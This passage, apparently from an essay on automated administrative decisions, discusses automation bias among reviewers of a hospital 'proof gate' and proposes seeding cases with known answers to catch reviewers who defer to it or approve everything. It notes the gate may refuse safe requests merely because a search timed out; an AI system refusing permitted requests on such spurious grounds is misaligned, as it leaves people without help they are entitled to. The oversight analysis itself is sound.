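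Reviewers may also agree with the machine too readily. Citron found that hearing officers tended to presume that the computer was right, and *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) reports that similar psychological tendencies limited the value of judicial review. Citron cites studies in which people trained to expect this bias examined a computer's suggestions more carefully. She would also require officers to explain in writing why they relied on the computer. The bias could be stronger with a proof gate, because its refusals sound mathematical even when a search has only run out of time.

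Staff could just as easily make the opposite mistake and approve every appeal without reading it. A hospital could check for both mistakes by mixing invented cases with known answers into the real ones. If reviewers release 95 of 100 safe requests but also 40 of 100 harmful ones, they are not paying enough attention. If they release only 10 of the safe requests, they are probably deferring to the gate.
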